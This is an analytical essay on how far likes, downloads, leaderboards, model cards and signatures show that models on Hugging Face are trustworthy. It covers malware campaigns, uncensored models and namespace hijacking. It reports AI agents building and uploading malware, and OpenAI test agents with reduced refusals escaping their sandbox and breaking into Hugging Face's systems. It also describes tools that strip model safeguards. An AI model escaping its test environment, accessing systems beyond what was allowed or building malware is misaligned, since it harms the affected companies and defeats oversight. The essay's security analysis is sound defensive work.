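Users need an account to like a model on Hugging Face. Scripts can't add likes, a restriction intended to prevent spam, according to the company's *Hub Python Library documentation*. This slows cheats down, but they can still open extra accounts or pay other people to click. Sylvain Lesage of Hugging Face writes in notes that the trending list reflects likes from the past week, and warns that some users might be tempted to fake them. A new model can therefore reach the list on a short burst of likes, before anyone has used it for long. A malicious copy of a model called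 Privacy Filter also collected likes.

Downloads don't require an account. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts each request for certain files as a download. These files depend on the type of model, and the default is a small settings file. Requests for information about one of these files count even if the file isn't transferred, so the count can rise when a program only checks whether its saved copy is up to date.

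Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* adds that the download figures it gives publishers count repeat downloads by the same user. A company that runs 100 software tests a day, each requesting the same model, would add 3,000 downloads in 30 days, as many as 3,000 people who each try the model once. Someone could also make a model look popular by requesting it repeatedly, so downloads are probably easier to fake than likes.

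All-time download totals can also fall, as users reported in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. One reply suggested that Hugging Face might be correcting earlier counts but noted that outsiders couldn't tell.

Likes and downloads don't show whether a user ran the model, what went wrong, or whether they regretted downloading it. A disappointed user can withdraw a like but can't add a dislike, so a model with 1,000 likes may have ten unhappy users or ten thousand.

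Darknet buyers, by contrast, normally rate an actual order, and they can give a low score and explain why. Eschenbaum and Liebert's figures for the vendors from Evolution imply about four reviews for every seven orders. Likes are much rarer. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models, found an average of 15,461 downloads and seven likes per model, or about one like for every 2,200 downloads. Automated requests inflate the download counts, so the share of people who leave a like is probably higher, but it would have to be more than a thousand times higher to match the darknet's review rate.

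### Votes and leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a ranking that developers often advertise. These votes are better evidence than likes, because every voter has seen the model answer at least one question.

Voters who recognise a model by its style can still cheat by voting for it every time. Developers can also improve their position by choosing what to enter. For example, a developer might privately test ten equally good versions and publish only the best score. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the published score will be about 15 points too high on average.

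A good score may come from a version of the model that people cannot download. In April 2025, Meta publicised a high Chatbot Arena score for an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but released a different version.

Even a ranking that nobody had manipulated would measure only which answers people prefer. A backdoored model could win every comparison as long as nobody typed its trigger.

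### Where the downloads go

*Economies of Open Intelligence* avoids some problems with the public counts. It uses Hugging Face's own weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025, in which each user adds at most one download per model per day. Its main analysis counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its testing.

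The researchers also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which made up about 1.03 million of the hub's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of the downloads. In contrast, 2,875 models, about 0.15% of the total, received 49.6% of all downloads. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) attributes this share to the top 200 models, apparently by mistake, since the study's sample combined the top 200 models from each of 265 weeks.

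This concentration makes popularity more informative for some models than for others. Suppose a fault affects one user in every thousand. If 100,000 people use the model, at least one will almost certainly encounter the fault. If only 200 do, the chance that anyone encounters it is about 18%, and that person still has to recognise the fault and report it. More than half of the models on the hub have had fewer than 200 users, so the absence of complaints about them is little evidence that they work properly.

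Users also depend less on a few large companies. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40% to 60% of downloads. Since then, the share going to developers outside the top 20 has grown from about 20% to more than half. These figures count downloads of a modified copy toward the original model's developer where the records allow it, so lesser-known accounts probably supply an even larger share. Many of those publishers would lose much less from a scandal than Google would.

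Slow discovery of faults is another problem. Hugging Face's overview cites research showing that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. If a fault takes three months to discover, most users will have moved on, and the publisher will already have received most of the attention the model would bring.

### Flagged models that developers still use

Popularity would be more useful if users abandoned models once someone found a fault in them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* traced the use of 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. Hugging Face includes the company's findings in its security information.

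Of these models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared by name in public code on GitHub, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 projects. The researchers also found 419 models adapted from flagged ones, and 1,239 web apps on Hugging Face that referred to flagged models. Those apps had received 10,837 likes.

Some of these uses matter little, since the flagged model with the most mentions is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. The next, lxyuan/distilbert-student, which classifies text as positive or negative, is more serious. It had over 655,000 downloads, so anyone who judged it by that number would have thought it well established, but Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run commands when someone loads it. Even so, 449 GitHub projects mentioned it, and 82 web apps used it.

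The study by Nguyen and colleagues shows that a publicly flagged model can remain in wide use. Some developers may have adopted a model before Protect AI flagged it, and we would need the same figures for unflagged models to know whether the flags put anyone off. A flag also doesn't prove that anybody meant harm, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that not every use they found is exploitable.

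Nguyen and colleagues then examined 1,156 program files from 817 of the projects, excluding test files. They used software to trace what each program did with the model's name, and grouped the recurring patterns. None of the patterns included a check on where the model came from or whether anyone had altered it.

In 553 places, the code loaded a model in a way that exposed the code to the fault Protect AI had flagged in that model. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safeguard against malicious files. In another 261, it had one, but the developer had omitted it or switched it off. A programmer who copies a model's name from a tutorial may never visit the model's page, and the program fetches the file without checking the scan result.

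These findings cover what developers did but not their thinking when they chose a model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers may care more about performance and convenience than security, or may not know the risks, and call for surveys to find out.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that convenience matters. It examined 1,643 GitHub apps built to work with uncensored models and found that 30% used the Dolphin family of models. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, which includes Dolphin in its catalogue and can install it with one command. The instructions for 43% of the apps mentioned Ollama, while only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. People who build on uncensored models may not be typical developers, but there is no obvious reason why they would value convenience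 more than other developers do.

### What model cards leave out

Model cards could fill the gaps left by likes and downloads if they described what the publisher had tested and what had gone wrong. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 (75.2%) had some safety-specific content.

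Many publishers warn in their model cards that the model "may generate harmful content" without saying how they tested it, what failures they saw, or what kinds of requests caused them. Users can't learn from such a warning how one model differs from another. Publishers also seldom disclose whether they trained the model on another model's output, so users can't tell whether it might have inherited a fault.

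Chae and colleagues searched each model card for safety-related keywords based on risk categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and counted them. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the keyword count. The publisher made much more difference. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of these keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

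Counting keywords is a crude way to measure documentation, because a card can mention security many times without reporting any tests. The study also covers only very popular models, so it can't show whether their cards are better than those of obscure models, though they probably are. But someone choosing among well-known models can't use download counts to judge how well the publisher documented them.

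Users don't seem to penalise publishers for disclosing less. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data, and outsiders can't inspect that data if it isn't available. Models without available training data may have become popular for other reasons, such as better performance. If so, users accepted less disclosure in exchange, as we would expect if they can notice better performance but can't tell whether a model has a backdoor.

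### How many uncensored models there are

The signals so far say something, however imperfect, about what the downloader receives. The fourth safety property, no help with harm, concerns other people. Three counts give an idea of how many models on Hugging Face lack safeguards:

| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | up to March 2025 | uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models | 11,598 |
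| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | uncensored models, copies of them, and related datasets | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | over 6,500 |

The last count is probably the lowest because it depends on labels, not because the number of models has fallen. 10a Labs searched for more terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and used GPT-5 to sort the results. Only 3,471 of its 12,360 entries were original uncensored models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies, which are easier to run on home computers.

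The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A few very popular models raise this average. The tenth most-downloaded had 2.56 million, so the top ten alone had at least 25 million. These figures presumably include automated requests, so the number of people who used the models is much smaller.

Making an uncensored model used to require a working knowledge of how language models represent refusal internally. Heretic, a tool released in late 2025, does it with one command. 10a Labs found that publishers produced about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month afterwards.

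### Why users reward the removal of safeguards

People looking for an uncensored model see a refusal as a defect, so publishers advertise low refusal rates much as drug vendors advertise purity. Stokel-Walker describes a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose publisher claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Venice.ai, which sells access to uncensored models, commissioned one with a reported refusal rate of 2.2%.

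Reputation can work well in this trade because users can easily tell whether a model refuses their requests, so publishers who do a good job will attract more users. The busiest account for compressed copies, mradermacher, takes requests from users and has had about 3,000 discussions with them. But reputation here serves the users, not the people harmed by what the models produce.

GitHub stars, the site's equivalent of likes, show a similar pattern. Apps that used models from huihui-ai, a prolific publisher of uncensored models, made up about 7% of the apps 10a Labs found but had roughly 37% of the stars. Users may have liked these apps for their design or features as much as for the missing safeguards, but the missing safeguards didn't put them off.

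The harm can be serious when the underlying model is capable. Stokel-Walker cites tests by the AI company Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards.

Sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people, show the conflict most clearly. Downloaders want convincing pictures, but a model that earns better ratings for them may well do more damage to the people depicted.

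Such models are available on the hub, but it is hard to say how many. In June 2026, Transformer, the publication Stokel-Walker writes for, reported that Hugging Face hosted tools for making fake nude images of senior US political figures. A month later, Moon (2026) reported in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* that researchers had found "the majority of its models" would generate non-consensual deepfakes. That can't be true of the whole hub, because a great many of its models only handle text. The phrase more likely refers to the models that the researchers chose to test, in which case it wouldn't show how common deepfake models are.

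### The case for allowing uncensored models

A model with its safeguards removed can still have legitimate uses. A security team may need a model that will write attack code to test the team's own systems. Researchers studying refusals need to be able to switch them off. Novelists, doctors and others sometimes have good reasons to ask about violence or poisons, and a cautious model may refuse to answer.

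Findings from 10a Labs give some support to this view. It classified 411 of the apps it examined (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning that people could use them for good or ill. General chatbots made up 37% of all the apps, cybersecurity tools 16%, and document-processing tools 16%.

The 25% figure does not estimate how much use is malicious. The true share could be higher, because criminals have good reasons not to publish their tools on GitHub, or lower, because many malicious apps may never be run while a single harmless chatbot may have many users.

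Defenders of these models can also argue that a ban would achieve little because anyone can now remove the safeguards with one command. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove them themselves, but that distributing ready-made models to everyone is different.

The evidence from 10a Labs weakly supports Woodward on this point. The number of new apps built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase sped up in mid-2025, before Heretic appeared and around the time Ollama was making the models easier to install. This suggests that convenience affects how many people build on them. But open models also improved during this period, which could explain much of the growth.

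Andrew Arditi, who helped discover the method behind abliteration, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about the question. That seems reasonable. A rating system can't settle the question because it doesn't record who used a model or what they did with it.

### What Hugging Face's content policy can do

The ban on models designed for hacking doesn't automatically cover a model that merely lacks safeguards, so Hugging Face has to judge the publisher's intent. It may have little evidence of that intent except the model's name and description.

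Enforcement seems uneven even when a model's description is explicit about its purpose. The "offensive cyber" model that Hugging Face took down in October was a version of GLM-5.3. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that another version was still available from a different publisher, who described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested its ability to produce ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and not others.

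If Hugging Face does judge mainly by labels, publishers can get around the policy by choosing a milder name. Darknet moderators had the same difficulty with fentanyl, but Hugging Face, unlike them, can run the models and see what they refuse. Running them would cost money, and the results alone wouldn't show what the publisher intended.

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original uncensored model, usually in other people's accounts, so taking down the original leaves the copies in place. Huihui-ai's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies. Other copies were available through Ollama, which Hugging Face doesn't control.

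10a Labs concludes that this makes the supply hard to stop, but its figures also suggest that Hugging Face could reduce it. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies on the site, so Hugging Face could remove thousands of them by acting against a few publishers. One of the three, Triangle104, had 936 copies, and its profile and models disappeared from the site after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them. People who had already downloaded the files still have them, but newcomers would have to look elsewhere.

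The developers of the original models can set their own rules too. Only 106 of the 500 popular models in Chae and colleagues' study had an acceptable-use policy. Alibaba has one for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it, and most Qwen models come with a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict how people use them. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence conflicts with the policy and often overrides it. Developers also have few practical ways to find out how people use a model after downloading it.

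## Incident reports: malicious models that looked trustworthy

Publishers of uncensored models are usually open about what they have removed, but someone who wants to infect a downloader's computer has to hide the malware. The easiest way is to imitate a page that people already trust, as several attackers did on Hugging Face in 2026. Their fakes failed on safe loading and identity, the two properties that inspection should protect best.

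### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal information in text and blanks it out. Within weeks, an account called Open-OSS was offering a copy whose description matched OpenAI's word for word (The Hacker News, 2026).

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, examined the copy on May 7. According to its *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the model card linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The card differed from the original only where it told users to run an included program, which stole passwords on Windows.

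The fake reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 504 had usernames made of a first name, a last name and digits, and 153 had usernames made of an adjective, a noun and digits. Real people choose names like these too, but it is very unlikely that 657 out of 667 would.

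The evidence that the downloads were fake is less direct. They arrived at almost four per second, a rate a script could easily produce. But some presumably came from real people who saw a popular new model that seemed to be OpenAI's. If 1% of the downloads were real, they came from at most 2,440 people, and if 10% were, from at most 24,400. Inflating the count made the page look safer and hid how many people the attack had reached.

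The attacker needed surprisingly few likes to reach first place. Qwen3.8-27B, which became the most-liked model on the hub, averaged roughly 430 likes a day in its first month, though its first days were probably busier. So a few hundred accounts were enough to compete with the hub's biggest releases for a day. The attacker also imitated a model only a week or two old, when few users would have known which account was genuine.

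HiddenLayer reported the fake to Hugging Face, which had removed it by May 8. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a publisher called anthfu, which had six repositories (the sets of files behind individual pages) with nearly identical malware, under names such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anthfu had uploaded them on April 24, and they apparently went unnoticed until HiddenLayer's report 13 days later. The fake at the top of the trending list had attracted an expert within a day, so a patient attacker might do better without using fake likes to gain attention.

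### The fake Qwen2 models

Attackers can also use a familiar name instead of building popularity. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an early example from March, in which somebody passed off a malicious file as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2. The file had 108 downloads in the three days before it was discovered. Every scanner on Hugging Face either showed "No issue" or had not yet run. A clean scan result gave users little reason to check the file size, which could have shown them that something was wrong. The file was only 10.2 kilobytes, whereas a working Qwen2 model takes up hundreds of megabytes even when compressed.

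The security company Pluto Security found a much larger campaign in the autumn. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that it began in September and used 31 repositories under seven accounts. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2 and aimed at people who run models on servers with graphics cards. Together they had more than 32,000 downloads. MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny accounted for 28,412 of these by October 28, although it contained no model.

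The attack worked only if users allowed the publisher's code to run on their machines. Hugging Face's automatic checks did not catch it. The test model's 28,000 downloads probably made matters worse by making it look trustworthy.

Pluto Security warns that a download doesn't necessarily mean an infected server, and that automated tests could have produced much of the download count. But there were certainly some victims. The attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency that the malware mined on other people's machines. Pluto Security also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in.

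Pluto Security found the first wave partly by luck, because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the accounts after receiving reports, but 19 more repositories appeared a few days later. When Antipov wrote on October 31, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular fake, but a copy under another account was still available.

This is the cheap pseudonym problem that Friedman and Resnick modelled. With each removal, the attacker lost some accounts that had been free to open, and the download count started again from zero. Five thousand dollars isn't much, but someone with no legitimate business to lose may keep trying for that amount.

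### A campaign run by an AI agent

The software company JFrog found an attack that took even less effort. On November 24, a new account published a model labelled as a tuned version of Llama 3.2, Meta's open-weight model. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the fake, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent, ARTEX, is a tool for attacking computer systems and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

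Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tried the malware on its own machine. The malware worked and sent the agent's passwords and task list to Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account had changed its name from hfusr5488184 to akashdutta1030, which looks more like a person's name, and had published a fake version of a model from the French company Mistral. Hugging Face issued no warning about this second fake.

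Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had reached anyone else. Only two of the repositories carried the names of well-known models. The rest were for technical tests and storing stolen data, so a count of malicious repositories can overstate how many were meant to fool users.

Users could easily have stayed safe by avoiding new accounts with no record. But the agent could change its name within hours, and it could presumably also have let the account age for a few months. Neither would have taken its operator much time. If AI agents make this kind of work easy, past attack rates may be a poor guide to future ones.

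### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

The reports so far describe attacks that people happened to find. Estimating how common such attacks are requires searching the whole hub, which Düzgün, a security researcher, did for the Malspark project on November 26. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the search covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious ones, from two publishers. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

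All five used GGUF, the usual format for models that people run on their own computers. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. The rate is therefore

5 / 226,310 = about 1 in 45,000.

Using all 3.27 million repositories would give a rate of about 1 in 650,000, but that makes the hub look safer by including models that couldn't have carried one half of the attack. Both rates are based on only two attackers, so one more could have changed them considerably.

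Düzgün reports more than 2,400 victims in the title but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Even those who downloaded the models weren't necessarily infected. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), loading the files did no damage unless the user also pasted a strange command that the model printed or had given an AI agent permission to run commands.

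The five models were uncensored, which may have helped the attackers. A developer such as Alibaba doesn't publish uncensored versions of its own models, so users have no official page to compare them with and are used to getting them from strangers. One publisher, Mir2k, called its more popular fake "Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF". The first word matches huihui-ai's name and would have suggested to regular users that the model was a compressed copy of huihui-ai's work. Such copies usually come from other accounts, so the unfamiliar publisher would have raised little suspicion.

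That model had 1,488 downloads within five days, and Mir2k's other model had 458, far more than most models on the hub ever get. People don't pick repositories at random, so a user's chance of coming across a malicious model may be higher than 1 in 45,000.

Mir2k also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected other developers to release soon, probably to have pages ready when users started searching for them. The fake Privacy Filter also took advantage of users searching for a new model.

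The five models were still online when Düzgün published on November 27. Hugging Face had disabled them all by November 28, but their combined download count had risen to 2,807. Some of the 379 extra downloads may have come from security researchers collecting samples. A copy of one model was still available from Ollama.

### What Düzgün's search left out

Düzgün looked for programs hidden after the model's parameters and for malicious instructions in the chat template, a small program that prepares the user's messages for the model. Harmful behavior learned in training would be in the parameters themselves, where this search can't find it. The 1 in 45,000 is therefore an estimate of whether models are safe to load and doesn't measure how common backdoors are.

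The rate was also measured on a single day, after Hugging Face had removed the fake Privacy Filter, the most popular fake Qwen2 and the AI agent's repositories, so it includes none of them. A hub that removes bad models within a day can host hundreds of them a year and still have very few on any given day.

A model can also change after a check. Mir2k uploaded its two models with harmless templates, replaced the templates on the day of Düzgün's search, and replaced them again about nine hours later. A search of templates a day earlier would have found nothing wrong with either model, although the hidden programs were already there.

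A page can also be malicious without containing a malicious model. In early December, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that attackers were using these pages to steer people toward software that steals their data. Searching model files won't find malware that a page only links to.

Broader definitions produce far higher rates. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI had examined more than four million models by May and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. That rate, 1 model in 77, is nearly 600 times Düzgün's. Much of the difference comes from definitions. Protect AI counts files that could run commands when opened, regardless of intent, while Düzgün counted actual attacks, so a newspaper could truthfully report either rate as the share of dangerous models on Hugging Face.

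### The break-in at Hugging Face

All these fakes came from outside accounts, while Hugging Face's owners kept control of the platform. In July 2026 they briefly lost some of that control to AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems, so the company had reduced their usual refusals (OpenAI, 2026). The agents, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke in to look for it.

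*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the entry of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's working systems to July 11. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits the company's own monitoring with discovering the attack. Hugging Face didn't yet know which AI model was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models on July 21. OpenAI also reports that its security team noticed the unusual activity internally.

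According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents reached production computers, an internal database, passwords and a small number of the company's source-code repositories. The system refused 84 of their attempts to access credential stores, but they opened one file containing 136 keys. They obtained permission to change things as well as read them.

Hugging Face found no altered models. According to its later account of the attack, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents opened five customers' datasets, which seemed connected to the test, and read some search records. The company found that no other public models, datasets or apps were affected, and it found no sign that the agents had changed the software it distributes.

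This evidence is fairly strong because Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, partly from the agents' own logs, and brought in outside specialists. Still, investigators can only report on the records they have. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that finding no unauthorised change to the company's software doesn't show that the agents were unable to make one.

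The good outcome also depended on the agents' goal. They were looking for material about a test and had no reason to tamper with anyone's model. An intruder trying to infect many computers might have used the same access to replace a popular file.

During those two and a half days, Hugging Face's users were in a similar position to Hansa's buyers, who couldn't tell that police were running the market. But Hugging Face told its users within three days of regaining control and advised them to replace their access keys. A registered company with customers, staff and a possible sale ahead has strong reasons to disclose a break-in, while an anonymous market operator has almost none.

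### How well the hub coped

The incidents differ more in how long the fakes went unnoticed than in how quickly Hugging Face acted on a report.

| Fake models | Who noticed | Time until discovery | Response | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 copy, March | an outside investigator | 3 days | removed after the report | 108 |
| Privacy Filter, May | HiddenLayer | under a day | removed by the next day | about 244,000, probably inflated |
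| Qwen2 copies, September–October | Pluto Security | unknown | accounts removed, but the attacker returned within days | over 32,000 |
| AI agent's models, November | JFrog | under a day | disabled the same day | unknown, no known victims |
| Uncensored GGUF models, November | Düzgün | 2 to 5 days | disabled within 2 days | 2,428, later 2,807 |

There is a reasonable case that the system works. Outsiders found every one of these fakes, and they didn't need the publisher's permission because anyone can inspect the files. Each discovery then protected everyone who hadn't yet downloaded the model. Hugging Face usually removed reported models within a day or two. The attackers' known gains were also small, about 16 cents per download in the largest Qwen2 campaign.

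Even so, inspection deserves most of the credit for this. In the published accounts, no fake was discovered because users complained or stopped liking it. User signals mainly helped the attackers, who bought or automated likes for one fake and benefited from a large download count on another.

The record is also incomplete in a way that favours the hub. We know only about the attacks that somebody caught, and two of the attackers gave themselves away, one by leaving backup files behind and the other by stealing their own passwords. More careful attackers would be missing from the table. Different searches also found different things, and antivirus programs and scanners raised no alert about the files that Düzgün found. If the hub's scanners and independent researchers had kept finding the same models, we could reasonably conclude that few remained. The tools look for different kinds of fault,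 so the lack of overlap doesn't prove that many more remain, but it is worrying.

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products, and Düzgün's report promotes a scanner too, though a free one. They have an interest in alarming headlines, and "2400+ Victims" is one. But if a company falsely accuses a named model of containing malware, others can easily disprove it by examining the file. I trust their technical findings more than their suggestions about how many people suffered. Their interest in publicity also helps users, because it leads them to fund inspections that nobody else has to pay for. They may not fund long searches through obscure models that would make no headlines.

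The number of victims is the largest gap, and Hugging Face could narrow it. For every malicious model it removes, it could publish the dates of upload, first report and removal, along with download figures that exclude same-day repeats, like those behind *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Outsiders could then see how many people each fake reached and how long the hub took to act. The figures wouldn't show how many people ran the files, but they would help show whether 244,000 downloads came from that many people or from one script.

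## Signatures and lineage: what proof of origin can show

Most of the fakes on Hugging Face relied on users treating the name on a page as proof of who made the file. A digital signature is better proof, because a user can check it without trusting the page, the hub or other people's likes.

### How a publisher signs a model

Signing starts with a hash, a short number that a program calculates from a file's contents. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing even one character changes the hash. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

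A model usually comes as several files, and changing any of them could do harm. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, a standard from an industry group for open-source security, therefore covers them all with one signature. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it, the publisher's software:

1. calculates a hash for every file;
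2. lists the files and their hashes in a manifest;
3. uses the publisher's private key, a secret number, to calculate a signature for the whole manifest;
4. saves the signature in a separate file that travels with the model.

The user's software recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. It then checks the signature with the publisher's public key, which anyone may have. If an attacker has altered the model, its hash won't match the manifest. If the attacker has rewritten the manifest too, the signature check fails, and the attacker can't create a valid new signature without the publisher's private key.

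Attackers can still sign with their own keys. The specification allows self-signed certificates, in which publishers vouch for their own names, so the fake Privacy Filter could have carried a valid signature from Open-OSS. The check is useful only if users specify whose signature they expect. IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for users of its Granite models, has them enter the IBM address that signed the model.

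Users also need a trustworthy source for the public key. Users who follow the instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* download the company's certificate from the same catalogue as the model. An intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace both, although a user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice.

### How a public log exposes misuse

A thief or a dishonest employee with access to a company's private key can produce signatures that pass every check. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, makes this harder to hide. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the publisher's software first proves its identity through a login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to the signature and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public list of signing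 events, and the publisher uploads proof of the entry with the model.

Suppose an employee secretly signs a malicious model in the company's name. If they keep the signature out of the log, they have no proof of entry, and users' software can reject the model. If they log it, the company can see a signature it didn't authorise. The log's operator can't quietly delete the entry later, because the operator regularly publishes a hash of the whole log, and anyone who kept an earlier hash could detect the change.

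However, the log doesn't stop the employee from signing. Somebody at the company has to monitor the log, and people may download the model before anyone warns them. Publishers can also follow the specification with ordinary long-lived keys and no log, in which case a stolen key could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Few publishers sign, and fewer users check

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google's security team built with Kaggle, Google's model hub. The prototype signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, then checks the signature and displays the result. These projects show that signing needn't burden publishers, but they aren't evidence that it is common.

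Signature checking has progressed less. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the systems that download and run models still leave signature checks to their operators. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically to detect damaged downloads, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate step for the user. Developers seldom seem to take such steps on their own, judging by the code that Nguyen and colleagues examined.

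Many users probably look for a badge instead. Hugging Face marks some organisations as verified, which can help users tell OpenAI's account from an imitation. But this badge applies to the account rather than to any particular file, so an attacker who stole the account's password could upload malware under it. NVIDIA's "Signed" badge does apply to the model, but anyone who relies on it without verifying the signature is trusting the catalogue.

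### Abandoned names

Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by the publisher's name and the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of the security company Palo Alto Networks found that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the name. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old address, such as "DentalAI/toothfAIry" in their invented example, and programs that requested the original would download the replacement.

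Users would have even less warning if the publisher had moved its models to another account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. But once somebody re-registers the old name and recreates the model's address, the redirect stops and users get that person's files.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that can run models from Hugging Face. They found models that Google still listed as verified for use although the publishers' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers. When Vertex AI ran the model, they gained access to the environment it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of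 open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

After receiving a report of the problem in February 2025, Google began searching daily for models whose publishers had disappeared and blocking their use. A hub could also stop new users from claiming deleted names. According to Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, some software registries already do this to prevent the same problem.

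Developers can protect themselves by pinning a version, which means requesting a model by name and by the identifier of one exact revision. Hugging Face stores models in Git, which calculates these identifiers from the contents, so a new owner can't put different files under the old identifier. The download fails instead of delivering malware. But a pinned program also misses the publisher's later corrections.

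A signature helps too, because the new owner of a name doesn't have the old publisher's key. But if the hub itself supplies the identity, as in the Kaggle prototype, somebody who is given a deleted name might be able to sign under it, unless the signature also records an account number that the hub never reuses.

### What a carried reputation was worth to drug vendors

Darknet vendors had a similar problem whenever a market closed, because a rival could register their username on the next one before they did. *Get Rich or Keep Tryin'* (Booij, Verburgh et al., 2021) explains that vendors therefore used their encryption keys as identification. A buyer could encrypt a message with the public key from a vendor's old profile. If the person on the new market could read it, they almost certainly had the old vendor's private key.

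Norbutas and colleagues used such links to follow vendors between the markets Abraxas, Agora and AlphaBay, with data on more than 7,500 seller accounts and 2.5 million pieces of feedback over three years. Vendors who brought a sales history did better than newcomers. But the vendors who kept their identities were mostly successful ones, and they may also have had better suppliers and more experience, so their past ratings may not explain the whole advantage.

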